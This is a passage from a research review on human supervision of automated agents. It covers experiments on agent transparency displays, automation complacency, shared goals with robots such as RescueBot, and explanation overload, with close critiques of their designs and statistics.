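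*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a second experiment, which dropped the plan-only display and separated predicted outcomes from uncertainty, which Mercado and colleagues had combined. All participants saw reasons, some displays added the predicted outcome, and the fullest display also added uncertainty. One prediction was that a particular aircraft would arrive first. A statement of uncertainty might be that nobody knew how long a search would take and that the agent was assuming a short one. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload again did not rise, but this time people took significantly longer to decide, presumably because they had more to read.

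### What does showing uncertainty add?

In the IMPACT experiments, people performed best when they could see what the agent was unsure about, but the effects on trust and usability ratings were mixed. According to Bhaskara's review, trust rose in the Mercado experiment only when the display included uncertainty, and usability ratings rose too. An early report of the Stowers experiment found that usability ratings fell. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn of potentially negative effects on both usability and trust. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of the interface, also found that usability seemed to drop while performance improved. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report two studies in which trust rose with more information but stopped rising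 when uncertainty was added.

These papers have overlapping authors and probably overlapping data, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent papers would be. The drop in usability is easy to believe, though, because a line about fog gives the operator one more thing to think about without indicating which plan to choose.

The other main American test of such displays used a robotic mule called the Autonomous Squad Member. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) reported modest gains in awareness and trust, none of which came from showing uncertainty. The choice of display accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how well people understood the robot's reasons and about 10 per cent of the variation in trust. In a related experiment, the robot's advice was either always right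 or right 67 per cent of the time, and the only effect was that people trusted the more reliable version more.

The mule study measured participants' awareness but not their decisions, because they had no recommendations to accept or reject. Since the IMPACT experiments measured decisions and left out awareness, the two together don't show whether people who chose better plans did so because they understood more.

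### The Western Australian vehicle task

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run the longest series of experiments on this question. A program called the Recommender proposes one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission as Plan A, and the participant accepts it or picks the other vehicle, Plan B. The better vehicle depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, each with a percentage weight that changes from mission to mission. Symbols on the map show weather and other conditions along each route and how much each one adds or takes away.

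For example, suppose travel time has 80 per cent of the weight. An aircraft needs 20 minutes to reach the search area and a ground vehicle needs 32. A storm on the aircraft's route adds 14 minutes, which makes the ground vehicle faster. If the Recommender adds only 10 minutes for the storm, it calculates 30 minutes for the aircraft and wrongly recommends it. The *low-transparency* display shows only the weight the Recommender gave each factor. The *medium* display also shows its final figures, 30 and 32, and labels the aircraft "better" on time. The *high* display adds a storm symbol and the 10 minutes, so a participant can see the mistake by comparing the 10 with the 14 on the map. When the Recommender leaves out the storm altogether, the symbol is missing.

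In the convoy and IMPACT experiments, the agent lacked a fact that the participant knew. In this experiment, all the information was on the screen, and the Recommender's mistakes were errors in calculation. The researchers also included some errors that didn't change which vehicle was better, so that participants could not do well by rejecting every plan with a mistake in it. After each mission, participants saw whether they and the Recommender had been right, which real operators seldom learn so quickly.

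#### When the advice is more or less reliable

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested 193 people, mostly students. Each person did 120 missions with either the medium or the high display, and with a Recommender that was right either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants had to choose a plan and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

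The high display increased the hit rate from 88 to 94 per cent. It also cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and self-rated workload from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100. Trust depended on how reliable the Recommender was, not on the display. An unreliable Recommender lowered the hit rate with the medium display but made little difference with the high display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that seeing the calculations stops people from rejecting good advice from an unreliable system.

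To score a hit, a participant had to both accept the right plan and judge correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Someone who accepted the right plan but misjudged the information counted as a miss. The high display may therefore have helped people mainly to spot mistakes in the information, which is valuable but doesn't mean that they turned down fewer good plans.

With the more reliable Recommender, the high display did not help people reject wrong plans. They rejected 65 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent with the medium display. People who used the high display with the less reliable Recommender rejected 76 per cent. The drop from 76 to 65 per cent looks like complacency, since people who expect fewer errors catch a smaller share of them, but the evidence is moderate. The reported p-value of 0.02 fits a one-sided test, the overall interaction between display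 and reliability was not significant (p = 0.12), and people with the more reliable (90 per cent) Recommender saw at most twelve wrong plans each.

#### When the program states its confidence

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared the low and high displays. Each of the 131 students did 100 missions with each display, and the Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and knew that these words meant 60 and 90 per cent.

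With the high display, students accepted about 91 per cent of the right recommendations, compared with 86 per cent with the low display, and d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. They took 10.7 seconds to make a correct decision instead of 11.7, rated their workload slightly lower, and rated the Recommender higher for trust and usability. But they rejected about the same share of wrong recommendations, 73 per cent with the high display and 72 per cent with the low one. Overall, correct decisions rose from about 82.5 per cent to 86.5 per cent, and nearly all of the improvement came from accepting good advice.

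In the practice missions, which students did without the Recommender, they got about 83 per cent right, at 14 seconds each. Compared with this, advice with little reasoning behind it seems to have saved them time without making them more accurate, and only the advice with calculations seems to have improved both speed and accuracy. The comparison is rough, because there were just 20 practice missions and the students were still learning.

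Tatasciore and colleagues describe the students as more biased towards agreeing when they had the high display, because c moved from −0.25 to −0.39. The word "biased" makes this sound like a fault. However, leaning towards acceptance makes sense when most advice is right. If a share r of the recommendations is right and both kinds of mistake cost the same, signal detection theory puts the most accurate setting at

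c = ln[(1 − r)/r] / d′.

With r at 0.75, this gives a best value of c of about −0.6 for the low display and −0.5 for the high one. The students were less ready to accept than they should have been, though the high display brought them closer to the best value. In real missions, a wrong acceptance may do far more harm than a wrong rejection. If it did three times as much harm, the best value of c would be 0, and the same students would have been much too ready to accept.

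The confidence labels made no difference to overall accuracy, time, workload or trust, but they did change how willing students were to accept advice. When the Recommender's advice was labelled highly confident rather than somewhat confident, students decided faster and accepted more correct advice (91 per cent against 87), but rejected less wrong advice (64 per cent against 74). Their d′ stayed about the same, so the labels did not help them tell good advice from bad.

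By Moray and Inagaki's standard, the students were not complacent when they checked less on missions labeled "highly confident". The Recommender was right in 45 of every 50 such missions, so someone who accepted all 50 recommendations without checking would have made 45 correct decisions. The students, even with their checking, averaged about 44. On the 50 missions with the weaker label, accepting every recommendation would have produced 30 correct decisions, and the students averaged 41. Their checking helped a great deal on the doubtful missions but not on the others.

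Tatasciore and colleagues found no added benefit from combining confidence labels with transparency. They had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to check the calculations at the right moment. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence while dealing with ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias, but many said they rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

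#### When operators choose how much to see

People might read an explanation more carefully if they have asked for it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The Recommender was right 80 per cent of the time. Every student did 50 missions with the low display, 50 with the high display and 50 in which they could choose.

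Students chose the high display in only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it took no extra time and did not clutter the screen. Individual use varied widely: in the second experiment, 21 students never asked for it and 12 asked for it every time. Students in the first experiment asked for it mostly in missions they had rated as difficult. They asked for it about equally often when the stakes were high and when they were low (40 and 37 per cent), even though a mistake in a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. It would be sensible to consider both the chance of an error and its consequences when deciding whether to check, but these students seem to have responded only to difficulty.

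Being able to choose did not make participants more accurate than having either display all the time. In the first experiment, it also came with a slightly higher workload, perhaps because choosing takes effort. Another team had found that people who could request information about unmanned vehicles when they wanted it decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, and were about as accurate. Those who could request the information did so in 68 per cent of trials.

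More surprisingly, the high display itself didn't help in the first experiment. Students accepted more right recommendations with it (92 per cent against 88), but the calculations made them more willing to agree (c moved from −0.30 to −0.48) without improving their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones (d′ did not change). The experiment had enough participants for a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size that the group had found before. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect the design was responsible, because it mixed low and high displays in random order and gave students six seconds to study the map before the advice appeared.

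They removed both features in the second experiment. The overall effect on d′ was still not significant (p = 0.07), although decisions were faster with the high display. The display made no difference to d′ in the first 50 missions. Among students who reached the last 50 missions, those with the high display did clearly better than those with the low one. Reading three bar graphs quickly may take practice. If so, a short experiment could miss a benefit that operators would gain within a day or two of use.

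### Why do people catch no more of the errors?

The main results for more against less transparency were:

| | Reliability experiment | Confidence experiment | First choice experiment | Second choice experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 193 | 131 | 73 | 88 |
| Displays compared | medium, high | low, high | low, high | low, high |
| Right advice accepted | 88% → 94%* | 86% → 91% | 88% → 92% | higher |
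| Wrong advice rejected | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| d′ | not used | 1.81 → 2.15 | no clear change | no clear change overall |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 → 13.5 s | 11.7 → 10.7 s | no clear change | faster |

*Participants also had to judge correctly whether the information was accurate.

For the 2025 paper, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments comparing low and high transparency, including the two disappointing ones. On average, high transparency led people to accept more right advice but not to reject more wrong advice. It also improved d′, speed, workload, trust and usability. The group has also found that transparency doesn't protect people against the effects of time pressure or a second task. In one vehicle experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, more transparency even led people to reject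 less of the wrong advice and lowered d′.

The rejection rate is the most important result for judging whether explanations reduce complacency, and it is disappointing. The high display contains everything a person needs to find the Recommender's mistakes. But its bars and green borders come from the Recommender's own calculations, so they will usually support its recommendation even when it is wrong. To find the mistake, a person has to compare the graph with the map, number by number. If some participants did that and caught more errors, while others read only the graph and caught fewer, the average rejection rate would hardly change.

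This could also explain why reasons did help people reject bad advice in the first convoy experiment and in the IMPACT study by Mercado and colleagues. In those experiments, the reason could direct the operator to the one message that showed whether the advice was right. In the Western Australian task, the operator may have to check three separate sums. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in how often the agent was wrong, in mission length and in many other ways.

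A researcher could test whether people use the explanation instead of checking for themselves by hiding each part of the screen until the participant uncovers it. People who uncover the graph but leave the map covered are relying on the explanation. Gegoff and colleagues and Tatasciore and colleagues both propose experiments that use this method or eye-tracking, because they cannot tell from their present data whether people failed to read the calculations or read them without understanding.

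### More accurate, but more aware?

The SAT model, which guided most of these displays, is meant to improve situation awareness and, as a result, decisions. There is less evidence for the improvement in situation awareness than for the improvement in decisions. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched three databases for experiments in safety-critical work and kept 17 out of more than 1,500. Only nine measured situation awareness. Five of those found some improvement, two of them with mixed results.

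Six of the 17 studies asked people to respond to an agent's proposals, as in the vehicle tasks. The results on decisions were fairly good:

- Three studies found that transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones, and one found no effect.
- People responded more slowly in one study, faster in two, and at the same speed in another.
- None of the six found a change in workload.

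Workload rose in two of the 17 studies. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the fuller displays. In the other, participants reported more *physical* demand, which the researchers attributed to the amount of text to read.

Only one of the six proposal studies measured awareness. Its participants looked for violations of mission constraints in an agent's plans for an unmanned aircraft that worked with a helicopter. When the agent was more transparent, they scored higher on SAGAT, but their self-ratings on SART did not change. SART tends to follow people's confidence, so the SAGAT result is more believable. That result is the review's only direct evidence that people who judge an agent's proposals know more when the agent shows its reasons.

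Van de Merwe and colleagues couldn't calculate an average effect because many of the studies reported too few statistics. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, along with two narrative reviews, to support the conclusion that more transparency can go with more accurate use of automation without adding time or workload. That agrees with most of the vehicle experiments, but it doesn't settle the question about awareness. Tatasciore and colleagues did not measure awareness in 2024, though they found a benefit on nearly everything they did measure.

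People can make better decisions without being more aware of the situation. In the Western Australian task, the high display graphs the total effects of storms and fog, so students don't have to add them up themselves. They can decide a second sooner and be right more often. But they might know less about the storms because they never had to think about them, which would be the passive processing Endsley and Kiris described, even though their scores had improved. Or they might know more, because the graph showed which conditions mattered. Researchers could find out by stopping a few missions at random, blanking the screen, and asking students about the conditions.

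In one of the six proposal studies, airline pilots acting as ground operators had to land aircraft that could not reach their destinations, and a planning program recommended where to divert them. When the program showed more of its reasoning, the pilots did less to verify its plans. This gives some reason to worry, because they may have assumed that a well-presented plan was a good one. But they may also have needed fewer checks because the display already gave them the information they needed.

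## Does working toward shared goals keep people engaged?

An operator whose only job is to accept or reject a machine's plans can stay passive however good the explanations are. Some researchers therefore want people and machines to share goals, in the hope that someone with a stake in the work, or a part in it, will keep following it. "Sharing goals" can mean at least three things:

- Each side knows what the other is trying to achieve. If the operator of the drone team knows that the route-planning agent is trying to get both banks searched by 15:00, she can tell that something is wrong when it sends all four drones to the south bank.
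- Both sides answer for one result. If the operator's own assessment depends on how much of the valley the team searches, a bad route costs her something even though the agent planned it.
- The goal needs work from both. If the agent can't plan a route until the operator has marked where a walker saw smoke, she has to look at the map.

By the earlier rule, a check is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c, the time and effort it takes. Knowing the agent's goal should raise d, the chance that a check catches an error. A joint result raises L, the loss the operator herself feels. Joint work should lower c, because she is already looking at much of the same information. But all three effects could be smaller than expected. People sometimes make less effort when a partner shares the responsibility, and people who see a machine as a teammate may be more willing to believe it.

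### Knowing each other's goals

Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, propose a display called Goal Terrain, which builds on the SAT model but is organised around the team's plan. The display breaks the plan into goals and subgoals. For each one, it shows which other goals have to come first, which people and machines are assigned to it, any deadlines, and what the planners expect, such as good weather. During the mission, it marks where events differ from the plan, updates the chance of reaching each goal, and suggests ways to repair the plan.

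Their example is a scout team of one person, two ground robots and a drone that must deal with a suspicious package on a road before a convoy arrives. The person must stay at a safe distance. The drone can watch for an ambush or look for a remote detonator, but not both. If the team planned for one package but finds several, the display might suggest bringing in more robots, or slowing or diverting the convoy, and show how each choice would affect the convoy's arrival.

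Nobody has tested Goal Terrain, and Carraway and colleagues say that someone first needs to build an interface for a specific use. Whether it would keep people engaged is also unclear. Carraway and colleagues expect shared goals to reduce how often people have to intervene, which would save effort but give them less reason to follow events. The display is itself an automated monitor, and it can only mark departures from expectations that someone has entered. If nobody has entered the possibility that the airspace closure may grow, the operator could see a plan with no warnings and reasonably think that nothing is wrong.

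Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested a simpler kind of goal-sharing and analysed results from 279 people recruited online. Each person played a "worker" who had to cross a grid to one of four numbered stations. A program called the fetcher had to work out the worker's station and bring the right tool there, and the pair did better the fewer steps they took. When the worker stepped away from a station, the fetcher divided that station's probability by 20, then rescaled all four probabilities to sum to 1. If all four stations started out equally likely, one step away from two of them left the other two at about 48 per cent each.

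Some participants could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and some could not see it. The groups did not differ significantly in number of steps (p = 0.97), time taken (p = 0.93), satisfaction (p = 0.11) or workload (p = 0.24).

The paper nevertheless reports that sharing these beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration. Its evidence is their written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Among people who could not see the fetcher's beliefs, 36 per cent described being confused by it. Among those who always could, 49 per cent described deliberately trying to influence it. These comments make it plausible that the display helped people understand their partner, but there was no clear difference in the satisfaction questionnaire, where everyone answered the same questions.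 Amitai and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which a machine that shared its intentions gained people's trust without improving performance.

The display may have added little because participants could guess most of what it showed from their own steps and the fetcher's movements. The goal was the participant's too, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people learn the *machine's* goals. The fetcher also gave no advice that a careless person might have wrongly accepted.

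### Answering for one result

Telling people that a machine is their teammate makes them feel better about it but doesn't seem to make them perform better. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report to the US Air Force, describes two experiments on this that Walliser and colleagues published in 2019. In each, 60 participants defended ships against missiles in a game designed to train US Navy personnel. Half had a human partner at the next computer. The others saw a running computer with nobody at it and believed that their partner was an autonomous program.

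In the first experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the partner was a teammate and that they should aim for the best team performance. They told the rest to treat the partner as a tool they could direct or bypass. The teammate group gave higher ratings on six of ten questionnaires, including those on trust, shared goals and how much they and the partner depended on each other, but did not score better in the game.

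In the second experiment, half the participants prepared for the mission by playing a cooperative version of *Tetris* with their partner, while the other half did an exercise to set goals and clarify who would do what. The exercise led to higher ratings on nine of the ten questionnaires and better results on all three performance measures.

Shaw credits the improvement to better social relations between person and machine. However, people who had set goals and clarified roles had also been thinking about the mission, while people who had played *Tetris* had not. The exercise might have helped just as much if they had done it alone. The experiment also can't separate the effect of setting goals from that of clarifying roles. If the roles caused the improvement, it may have come from knowing which missiles to leave to the partner. That helps the score but is the opposite of watching the partner's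 work.

Neither experiment measured whether participants noticed their partner's mistakes, and the higher trust ratings could be a bad sign. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) told some of their 56 participants that they were interdependent with a computer. They saw themselves as more cooperative and more similar to the computer, but they were also more open to its influence. That openness helps when the computer is right, but a sense of being on the same team could also lead people to accept its wrong answers more often.

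Another experiment in Shaw's report comes closer to measuring whether people monitor a machine partner. Thirty people each received $50 and played a seven-minute air-defence game. Each participant had four drones to protect one zone, and an automated partner had four to protect another. Both zones counted towards the participant's score. If the score fell short of a set standard, some participants would lose $10 and others $40.

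People who could lose $40 stepped into their partner's zone more often and let fewer enemies through. They did not score significantly higher, possibly because destroying an enemy in the partner's zone earned fewer points than leaving it to the partner. Shaw concludes that people with more at stake may rely on automation too little and give themselves unnecessary work.

The scoring rules make it possible to work out when stepping in was worthwhile. For the more valuable targets, the participant gained 50 points if the partner destroyed one in its own zone and 30 for destroying it there herself, and lost 30 if it got through. If the partner destroys such targets with probability q, leaving one alone is worth an average of

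50q − 30(1 − q) = 80q − 30 points.

That is less than 30 when q is below 0.75. The threshold is the same for the less valuable targets, which were worth half as much in each case. The calculation assumes that stepping in always succeeds and takes nothing away from the participant's own zone. Shaw does not report how often the partner succeeded, so the extra interventions could have been sensible supervision or unnecessary interference.

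Everyone's score depended on both zones, so this experiment varied the size of the stake, not whether the result was joint. It suggests that people watch a partner more closely when its failures could cost them real money. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment had not responded this way to higher stakes, but perhaps the $40 out of $50 at stake here was harder to ignore.

### Work that neither can finish alone

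The best argument for using shared goals to counter complacency comes from Johnson and Bradshaw's theory of *interdependence*. Verhagen (2026) describes the theory and tests parts of it in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*. The theory concerns joint activity, in which each partner's actions depend on the other's over a sustained period. A dependency is *required* when one partner lacks the ability, knowledge or equipment to do something alone. For example, if the route-planning agent can't interpret photographs, it needs the sensor operator to confirm a sighting before it redirects a drone. A dependency is *optional* when a partner could do the task alone but the two would be quicker together.

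To handle these dependencies, people need to be able to see what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence it. Johnson and Bradshaw argue that people who work with a machine this way also learn how far to trust it, because they keep finding out what it can and can't do. This resembles Endsley and Kiris's idea that active processing keeps people in the loop.

#### More awareness, but also more work

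In Verhagen's first experiment on interdependence, 72 participants each worked with RescueBot, a simulated robot on a two-dimensional map, to find eight disaster victims and bring them to safety within ten minutes. Everyone did the task twice. In one version, the person and RescueBot had four victims each and separate drop-off points. In the other, they shared one list of eight and one drop-off point. RescueBot also needed the person to carry critically injured adults and to tell injured boys and girls apart.

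RescueBot communicated in one of four ways, with 18 people in each group. Verhagen stopped each mission twice and asked eight SAGAT questions about what RescueBot had done, found or was doing. The average shares of correct answers were:

| RescueBot's messages | Separate tasks | Interdependent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help only | 18% | 56% |
| Its actions and findings | 42% | 59% |
| Actions and findings, always with reasons | 47% | 71% |
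| Reasons mostly once, fewer messages late in the mission | 44% | 69% |

People knew much more about RescueBot when they depended on it, especially those whose robot volunteered no information. Verhagen suggests that they paid more attention because they had to. But the questions differed between the two versions. In the interdependent version, two of the eight questions were about which victims RescueBot couldn't carry and which it couldn't identify. Its requests for help revealed the answers, even in the group where it said nothing else. Those two questions are worth 25 percentage points, so they could account for much of the increase, but not all of the 38-point rise in that group.

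In the interdependent version, self-rated workload also rose from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100, trust fell, and teams performed worse. Verhagen had made RescueBot less capable as well as making the work more interdependent, and either change could have caused these effects. Awareness seemed to matter more when the partners depended on each other. Each extra percentage point of awareness was associated with 0.27 more points of team performance in the interdependent version, compared with 0.10 in the other.

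People also relied on RescueBot less in the interdependent version, but this is weak evidence that they were less complacent. Verhagen measured reliance by how many of the victims that a person found first were then rescued by RescueBot. RescueBot could no longer carry critically injured adults, so the task itself forced this number down.

Explanations partly had the opposite effect. People relied more on RescueBot when it gave reasons than when it only asked for help. When the work became interdependent, people took on significantly more of the rescues themselves only when the robot gave no reasons. Verhagen interprets this as a sign that reasons helped the partners divide the work, but the reasons may also have made people content to leave more of it to the robot. Because RescueBot made no mistakes in this experiment, the results fit both interpretations.

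#### One piece of wrong advice

Verhagen's second experiment is the closest to a direct test, because RescueBot did give wrong advice. Eighty people did a similar rescue task in four groups of 20. In the first group, the person and RescueBot could each do everything alone. In the second, only RescueBot could clear obstacles and only the person could carry victims. In the third, they could work alone but were four times as fast together. In the fourth, they had to do every action together.

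Three times during the mission, RescueBot forecast rain and advised the person to take shelter or carry on. Anyone caught in extreme rain lost ten points, a heavy penalty when the best possible score was 36. The first and third forecasts were right. The second promised light rain and told people to carry on, but the rain was extreme. Verhagen reports cumulative rates of appropriate reliance, which imply that the following numbers of people took the advice:

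| Arrangement (20 people each) | First advice (right) | Second advice (wrong) | Third advice (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each can do everything alone | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Each does different tasks | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Can work together to save time | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Must work together | 16 | 18 | 19 |

The middle column rises from 12 at the top to 18 at the bottom, whereas it should fall if joint work made people less complacent. The differences between groups are not significant (p = 0.19), and with 20 people in each group and one wrong forecast, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

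It is also doubtful that following the wrong forecast showed complacency. Participants had no weather map to compare it with, and RescueBot's only earlier forecast had been right. Someone who took shelter anyway was being cautious and had not discovered an error. Participants also couldn't learn about RescueBot's forecasts by clearing trees and carrying victims with it. Joint work might help people catch mistakes only in the tasks they share.

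Verhagen emphasises that participants' trust in RescueBot, which they rated after each rainfall, followed its record of right and wrong forecasts more closely in the groups that worked together. The correlation was 0.69 for people who had to work together and 0.42 for those who could do everything alone. Trust stayed significantly below its starting level after the third forecast only in the two groups with joint actions. Verhagen takes this as first evidence that joint work helps people trust a machine to the right degree.

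However, RescueBot told everyone whether each forecast was right before they rated their trust, so they didn't have to notice errors themselves. Trust started higher among people who had to work together (4.14 against 3.91 out of 5), dropped further (to 3.01 against 3.24), and ended at almost the same level in both groups (3.73 and 3.69). A larger drop after being told a forecast was wrong makes the correlation stronger, but it doesn't mean that these people would be better at spotting the next wrong forecast.

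### Doing part of the adviser's job

A person can also share the work of reaching a recommendation, for example by studying the conditions before the machine gives its advice. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested this with people who decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Each participant made ten decisions. For each one, an AI adviser produced a landing path, and the participant saw six charts of its features, such as speed and heating. The participant chose whether to land or abort, then saw the adviser's recommendation and made a final decision.

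The researchers sent some participants straight to the six charts and first showed others the conditions around Mars (satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry). Some of this second group also had to answer a question about each condition. Separately, half of all participants only looked at the charts, while the other half had to mark each one "good", "bad" or "maybe".

In the first phase, with 90 people, the adviser was always right. People who had seen the conditions agreed with it more often before they knew its recommendation. Those who had not seen them changed their minds more often after learning it, and all groups ended up agreeing with the adviser about 90 per cent of the time. The first report of this phase, *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, calls the changes of mind over-reliance. That seems harsh, since the adviser was always right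 and these people had less information of their own.

The second phase is a better test. Another 90 people worked with an adviser that was right only 60 per cent of the time and failed in certain weather. Knowing the conditions significantly changed how often people agreed with its wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006). That agreement fell towards 40 per cent as participants did more with the conditions, while agreement with right recommendations tended to rise. So they became better at telling good advice from bad, but they still accepted many errors. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

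Marking the charts had no clear effect. People who marked them tended to agree with the unreliable adviser at a rate closer to the ideal 60 per cent, but the difference was not significant, and neither was the effect on accepting wrong recommendations (p = 0.12). Srivastava and colleagues at one point call marking effective with unreliable advisers, but they conclude that they can't recommend it in general. Each combination of conditions had only about 15 people, so a modest benefit remains possible.

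The clear benefit appeared with the screens about conditions, which gave people new information, including the weather that caused the adviser's errors. Marking a chart gives people more to do but no new information, so being active may matter less than having something to check the advice against. Comparing people who answered questions about the conditions with people who only looked at them would help settle this, but the published tests treat all three levels of information together.

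Dividing the labour can also keep people from seeing the machine's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. When people saw the model's top two answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right. They did not improve meaningfully on the questions it had got wrong, and adopted a wrong answer to those more often than not. People who worked on smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues which found that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either alone when the AI does only part of a task.

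A person who never sees the machine's answer can't copy it, so this arrangement removes one opportunity for automation bias. But someone still has to combine the parts. If the operator judges which of two paths looks safer and the route-planning agent builds the rest of the route, she may judge the paths well but know nothing about the rest.

### What a direct test would need

No published experiment seems to have varied whether a goal needs work from both partners and then measured how thoroughly people check the machine. The indirect evidence suggests only that people will know more about the parts of a machine's work that their own next step depends on. It gives little reason to think they will check the other parts more. They might check those parts less, because joint work adds to their workload and, on Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people direct their attention to where they have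 to act.

Researchers could test this with the drone team. One group of operators would approve complete routes. Operators in the other group would have to choose where each drone enters its sector before the agent could finish the route. Both groups would see the same map and the same reasons, and the researchers would record what each operator opened before approving a route. To separate the effect of working jointly from the effect of sharing a result, they could pay half of each group for the whole team's performance and the other half only for their own decisions.

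The agent would make two kinds of rare mistake. Sometimes the route into a sector would cross closed airspace, which an operator might notice while choosing the entry point. Other times the flight home would use too much of the battery, which is unrelated to choosing the entry point. If joint work makes people more watchful in general, the second group should catch more mistakes of both kinds. If it only shifts their attention, they should catch more of the airspace mistakes and perhaps fewer of the battery ones.

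## When do explanations fail to help or make reliance worse?

Explanations help on average but sometimes clearly fail. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Sargent and colleagues' meta-analysis of 89 transparency experiments found benefits for error rates, speed, trust and situation awareness. It also found signs that people rely too much on a transparent machine when it is wrong. The failures have several causes, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, a longer explanation may be easier to check but leave the operator less time for other tasks.

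### Reading takes time from the work

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured awareness and performance in two separate experiments with the same *Minecraft* task. A person and a robot had to complete a house of 89 objects as quickly as possible. The robot collected materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build. The robot chose its actions with a small decision tree, in which two questions about the state of the game led to one of four actions. It used a second tree of the same size to guess what the person was doing.

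The researchers compared three displays. One gave no explanation, one gave a short phrase stating what the robot had decided, and one showed the decision tree with the current path highlighted. In every case people could also see the game from the robot's point of view.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and answered SAGAT questions every two minutes. Neither explanation improved their perception of what was happening, probably because the video already showed it. Both improved their understanding of the robot's decisions, and the tree also helped them predict what the robot would do next.

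In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot, once with each display. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built the same house alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but they did not finish faster with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the robot showed both of its trees than when it showed only the tree for its own actions.

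Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict a helpful robot well enough, so reading about it only took up their time. This is plausible, but they did not record what anyone read. They attribute the novices' trouble with the tree to information overload, but do not report a significant difference in workload ratings. They also split a small sample into two groups after looking at its build times. The people in the awareness experiment only watched, so we don't know whether busy builders learned anything from the tree.

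*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found a similar difference between more and less experienced controllers. Heatmap explanations reduced workload, and less experienced controllers reported the greater benefit, while some experienced ones preferred a system without explanations. Explanations can therefore also save effort, perhaps because people can take in a heatmap at a glance. In *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that includes 20 papers on explanations, higher mental load came particularly from showing several types of explanation at once.

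### A theory of overload

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, model mathematically why more explanation can hurt. They argue that explanations make people question their own judgement, which uses up working memory and gradually reduces their sense of control over their decisions (*autonomy*). In their model, a person disengages once autonomy falls below a threshold. People with more working memory have a lower threshold and stay engaged longer.

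In the model, autonomy fluctuates at random around a trend that depends on the amount of information, I, on a scale from 0 to 5. With the values that Margondai and Mouloua chose, the trend is

μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05I − 0.01I².

Autonomy tends to grow when *I* is below about 1.5 and to shrink when *I* is higher. At *I* = 4, the trend in autonomy is −0.26, and a person with average working memory disengages after about 25 minutes. Under the theory, it is therefore better to give explanations while a person's sense of control is high and withhold them when it is low.

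Margondai and Mouloua report that simulations confirmed all five of their predictions. But the simulations ran the model's own equations thousands of times and compared the results with formulas derived from those equations. Agreement shows that the algebra matches the computer code, and no human participants were involved. The claim that a moderate amount of information is best is also built in, because the model assumes that the quality of decisions first rises and then falls with information:

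Q(I) = 10 × I × exp(−0.04I²).

Even with this assumption, the curve peaks at I = 1/√0.08, or about 3.5, whereas the paper reports the best decisions at 2. The paper also reports that 11 per cent of simulated people with average working memory were still engaged after 100 minutes at high transparency. But it gives an average of 25 minutes and a standard deviation of 11 for the same case, so at most about 2 per cent could have stayed engaged that long.

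Experiments with people have so far given the theory little support. In the vehicle tasks, workload ratings mostly did not rise with more transparency. In one of Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, the fuller display helped only in the later missions, when people should be most depleted according to the theory. Under the theory, accepting fewer recommendations is a sign of disengagement, but an overloaded person might instead become complacent and keep accepting them without checking.

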